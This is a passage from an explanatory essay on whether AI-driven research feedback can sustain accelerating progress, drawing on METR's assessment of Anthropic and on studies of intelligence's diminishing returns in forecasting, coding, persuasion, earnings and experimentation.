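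A simple model shows why one doubling is the dividing line. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency A grows at the rate

R/A^β,

where R is research effort and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If people do all the research, each doubling of their effort supports 1/β doublings of efficiency in the long run. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that doubling their efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much of it. Then R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes A^(1−β). If the first doubling takes a year, the outcomes are:

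| β | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 19% longer | 24.6 years |

Ideas become harder to find in all three rows, but progress slows in only one. This distinction matters for interpreting a well-known 2020 finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling the density of computer chips took over 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Ideas had clearly become much harder to find. But the number of researchers had doubled only about four times, while density had doubled roughly 20 times, or about five times for each doubling of research effort. Returns in other fields have often been much lower.

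For AI algorithms, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, which gives a return of exactly 1. The evidence for this is weak. The estimates of algorithmic progress they cite range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold a year for all parts of development combined. If research effort tripled every year, the return could be from about 0.4 to 2.1.

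### Is the feedback strong enough?

AI systems do not yet do all the research, so the full calculation has to include how much they help. With a return of 1, doubling research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency, which adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, a model that is 4.5 points better must then double research effort again, which is roughly 15% more effort per point.

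Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI has actually raised engineers' productivity by about 9% per point. They assume AI gave engineers little or no help when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Anthropic's engineers reported 16 points later that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to that rate. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so they conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough. They also think the feedback is getting stronger, because recent improvements seem to have helped researchers much more than early ones did.

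The conclusion depends on the return on research. If algorithmic efficiency has grown 10-fold a year, the loop needs about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. If it has grown 1.5-fold a year, the loop needs about 42%. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would lower the return. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

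Feedback can also speed up progress considerably without sustaining itself. At 9% per point, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency increases research effort by 48%, or 0.56 of a doubling. That extra effort adds 0.56 of a doubling in efficiency, the next round adds 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 doublings instead of one. If people and chips kept growing at their old rates, algorithms would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as before. Capability would rise only about 1.5 times as fast, because it also depends on training budgets, whose growth wouldn't speed up.

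### A twofold speed-up at Anthropic

METR studied the loop inside Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its main finding, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

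METR is confident that faster growth in training budgets did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though it considers this number very uncertain. Anthropic's own earlier estimates were a little lower because METR's includes models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from Anthropic's September report on Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from a later report.

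Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, either of which would exaggerate the acceleration.

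Even if the twofold estimate is right, it does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. Feedback as strong as Cunningham and colleagues estimated could produce a speed-up within METR's range if outside inputs kept growing. To test whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, researchers would have to find out whether progress would keep speeding up if those inputs stopped growing.

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal polls, those who used the best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. If a model only 4.5 index points better could really double research effort, the loop would reach the threshold. But METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by as much.

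Amdahl's law shows how large that difference can be. Suppose AI makes researchers' own work 12 times as fast but does not shorten the experiments they have to wait for. If their own work used to take 55% of the time, the company becomes only about twice as fast. Even infinitely fast researchers would make it only 2.2 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024. A company can reduce the wait by choosing ideas that need fewer or smaller experiments. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months but has little confidence in that conclusion.

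### What AI agents can do alone

Humans still direct most of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, succeed at the company's real research work:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is rapid improvement, but the agents still failed at more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. On METR's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached a horizon of over five hours in 2025. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that benchmarks exaggerate the length of real tasks that agents can complete. The technologist Ramez Naam makes a similar argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the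 time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

Success also varied between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. The parts of the work that AI can't speed up will hold back the rest, and some parts can only be sped up so far. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

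In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples but can reach only the low branches. The robot may be very productive in its first hour, but after that, more hours or more copies of it achieve little. Further progress requires a taller robot or people with ladders.

A contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible gives some idea of how much work improvements take once the easy ones have been made. A series of 82 improvements, mostly by people, made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, according to The Decoder. At that rate, the whole improvement would have taken about 5,600 hours. METR then let six AI models work on a version that people had already improved 78 times, with up to $10,000 of computing power. So far, agents have made only small contributions.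 Because they started after most of the easy gains were gone, the test is little guide to what they could do with a new problem.

### Feedback in hominins and AI companies

Hominins had feedback loops too, such as the one between better tools and larger populations. But they couldn't redesign their own brains, which changed only as useful mutations spread.

AI companies have similar loops, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for chips and researchers, although investors still provide much of the money. They also have the direct loop that hominins lacked, and each round takes much less time. A hominin generation lasted about 25 years, whereas Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

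## At which tasks does extra intelligence stop being useful?

A more capable AI model is not more useful for every task. In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, and a far more intelligent player could do no better against either of them. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He suggests asking, in the same way, how much being smarter helps with a given task and what else the task needs. The fitness return measures how much it helps with one task, leaving descendants.

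### Ceilings and chaos

Any task with a best possible result has a point beyond which more intelligence adds nothing, but that point can be far away. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that draughts ends in a draw if both players play perfectly. The proof took years of computing because the game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. No person can memorise the right move in all of them, so better players still beat worse ones.

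Forecasters face a different problem, because the atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every d days, starts at ε and makes the forecast useless once it reaches Δ, then the forecast is useful for

T = d × log₂(Δ/ε)

days. Take a doubling time of two days, a starting error of 0.1 °C and a limit of 3.2 °C. The error can double five times before it reaches the limit, so the forecast is useful for 10 days. Halving the starting error adds one more doubling, or two days. Measurements about a thousand times as accurate add ten doublings, so even they only extend the forecast from 10 days to 30.

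In the real atmosphere, reducing the error may help less. Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, argued in 1969 that errors in small features such as clouds grow faster than errors in large weather systems. Each halving of the error could then extend the forecast by less time than the one before. If the first halving adds two days, the next one day, the next half a day and so on, any number of halvings adds less than four days in total.

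Amodei therefore expects that even an incredibly powerful AI could predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today. Forecasters may still have room to improve, though. In 2023, Remi Lam and colleagues reported that Google DeepMind's AI model GraphCast beat the leading conventional system on about 90% of the quantities they tested.

### When thinking is not the slow part

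Many projects have a slow step that thinking can't speed up, so Amdahl's law applies to them too. Consider a ten-year project with eight years of thinking and two years of experiments. Thinking ten times as fast cuts the total to 2.8 years, which makes the project 3.6 times as fast. Thinking a hundred times as fast makes it 4.8 times as fast. Even if thinking becomes instantaneous, the experiments still take two years, so the project is five times as fast. The first doubling of thinking speed saves four years, while going from a hundred times as fast to instantaneous saves about a month.

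Software developers already show a pattern like this. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. By the time developers were using the full range of tools, including agents that work alone, their output had multiplied by these amounts:

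| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think releases rose less because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate that σ, which measures how easily more code can make up for a shortage of human effort at the next stage, is only 0.25, where 0 means not at all.

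In their model, output then stays limited even if code becomes free. If 1% more code would at first raise output at the next stage by θ%, unlimited code multiplies it by

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)).

With θ = 0.8 and σ = 0.25, this is 1.71, so an infinite supply of code adds 71%. The ten-year project gained much more from instantaneous thinking because its scientists could move straight to the experiments, whereas the reviewers here get more code but no more time to review it.

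In four large app stores, the number of new apps grew, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which, and their data leave out software that companies write for themselves, which can be useful without attracting customers. Their results for developers who chose to adopt AI may also not apply to other developers. Still, the gap between 17 times as much code and 1.3 times as many releases is too large to dismiss easily.

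### Contests that a small edge can win

Intelligence can be much more useful in a contest. If two rivals play 101 rounds and whoever wins more of them takes the whole prize, a player with a 50% chance of winning each round has a 50% chance of the prize. That rises to about 84% for a player with a 55% chance in each round, 98% at 60%, and 99.9% at 65%. A small edge helps a lot at first, but a player who already wins almost every contest gains little from getting better, and neither rival gains anything if both improve equally.

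Persuasion is often a contest of this kind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Each person then chatted by text with an AI model or a human who tried to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

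The debaters moved opinions by an average of 8.3 points more than a chat unrelated to politics did. The AI models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Many of the debaters later practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI seems to have won by saying more. It wrote 294 words per message and started replying in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. This is good evidence that writing speed helps in a text conversation, but weak evidence that a deeper thinker would find much better arguments. Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones.

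In a further experiment, people talked with an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

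Such an edge could decide a close vote the next day but might make no difference to a lopsided one a year later. A campaign also has to get voters to read its messages, which is harder than paying volunteers to chat for 14 minutes. If its opponent uses an equally persuasive AI, much of the advantage disappears.

### Do the cleverest people achieve more?

Camilla Benbow and David Lubinski have spent decades following thousands of Americans who did exceptionally well on a university entrance test at about age 13. Even within the top 1%, those with higher scores later earned more doctorates and patents.

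In 2021, Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris used four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain to look for a level of ability beyond which higher scores stopped being beneficial, and found none. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) cites a similar pattern among Finnish men. About 7% of those with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

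Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, used data on 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory military test of cognitive ability. Better-paid men scored higher on average, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them in pay.

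The two kinds of study ask different questions. Benbow and Lubinski start with people's ability and ask what they achieve. Keuschnigg and colleagues start with people's pay and ask how able they are. An invented population of 10,000 shows how both results can hold:

| Ability | People | High salary | Very high salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,000 | 900 (10%) | 90 (1%) |
| Able | 900 | 180 (20%) | 18 (2%) |
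| Exceptional | 100 | 40 (40%) | 4 (4%) |

Each step up in ability doubles a person's chance of a very high salary, so there is no threshold above which ability stops helping. But it also doubles the chance of a high salary, so both groups of earners contain the same mix of about 80% ordinary people, 16% able and 4% exceptional, and their average ability is the same. In this population, ability helps people reach a high salary, and luck or family background determines who goes further. The Swedish researchers suspect something similar, according to the University of Amsterdam (2023).

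Pay is also a poor measure of achievement. An exceptional mathematician may choose a job with a modest salary, and the economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators receive about 2% of the value of their innovations. But this can't fully explain the Swedish result, because Keuschnigg and colleagues found a similar but weaker levelling off in the most prestigious jobs.

The plateau may not exist outside Sweden. Terviö analysed Finnish data in the same way and found that average ability rose most steeply among the highest earners. In Finland, 29% of men in the top 1% of earnings had the highest of nine test grades, whereas in Sweden the share with that grade fell steeply near the top. *Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) confirmed the Finnish pattern and found nearly the same one in Norway, with more than 350,000 men in each country. Terviö calls the difference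 from Sweden a mystery. He counted business income as well as wages, which might matter, but nobody has shown that it does.

Most people with high intelligence scores also have other advantages. In Finland, for example, scores on a test of traits such as self-confidence rose with earnings in much the same way as intelligence scores did. Like the research on test scores and death rates, these studies are evidence against a ceiling on the benefits of intelligence near the human average, but they provide no evidence about minds far beyond the human range.

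### Can a smarter mind get around the limits?

Amodei lists five things that limit what extra intelligence can achieve:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data can be scarce. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
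- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and the need to avoid harm.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

He therefore expects AI that improves AI to have a smaller effect than many people imagine. But he thinks intelligence will find ways around most of these limits over time. A smarter mind could choose a different problem, learn more from each experiment or build something that removes the limit.

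When extra intelligence no longer improves performance at a task, how much a change of approach can help depends on the task. At noughts and crosses, a careful opponent can always avoid losing, so the only alternative is to play a different game. Chaotic systems offer more options. In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed adjustments can keep some of these systems in a regular cycle without a long-range forecast. Nobody can steer a storm this way, but a town can build stronger houses without knowing when the next storm will come.

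Extra intelligence can help a lot with experiments at first. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 chemicals kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a month. Testing them one at a time could take 999 months, or 83 years. Mixing 500 of them, testing whether the mixture kills the bacterium, and then repeatedly halving the group that contains the right chemical takes ten months. An even better plan is to prepare ten mixtures, with each chemical in a different combination of them, and test all ten at once. The pattern of results identifies the chemical after one month.

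No plan can guarantee an answer with nine such tests, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities. Thinking also can't make the bacteria grow faster. A scientist who knew enough chemistry to rule out most of the candidates would need fewer tests, but that knowledge came from earlier experiments. Real chemicals can also interfere with each other in a mixture, which would make the plan less reliable.

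If the experiments in the ten-year project took one year instead of two, the greatest possible speed-up would rise from five times to ten. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make major biological discoveries at least ten times as often, achieving 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments can't start until others have finished.

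His main evidence for high returns is that a few researchers make many of the big discoveries, and that some discoveries could have come much sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. This evidence is suggestive, but successful researchers also attract money and talented colleagues, and missed ideas look more obvious in hindsight. The tenfold figure is still a guess, and it could be too low if AI finds new ways to speed up experiments.

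In software, AI could take over more of the reviewing, which would remove the bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues describe. The next limit would be the number of hours a day people have to use apps. More apps would mostly compete for those same hours, unless developers built software that doesn't need an audience, such as programs that run factories.

Clinical trials look like a limit that only governments can change, but Amodei argues that many are slow because most new drugs barely work. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about

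16/d²

patients in each group, where d is the drug's effect in standard deviations. A drug with an effect of 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while one with an effect of 0.8 needs only 25. Better drugs would therefore need much smaller trials under the same rules, although regulators would still want larger ones to look for rare side effects. A drug against ageing would be harder to test. Even a very large effect on lifespan takes decades to observe, unless researchers find an early sign in the body that reliably predicts it.
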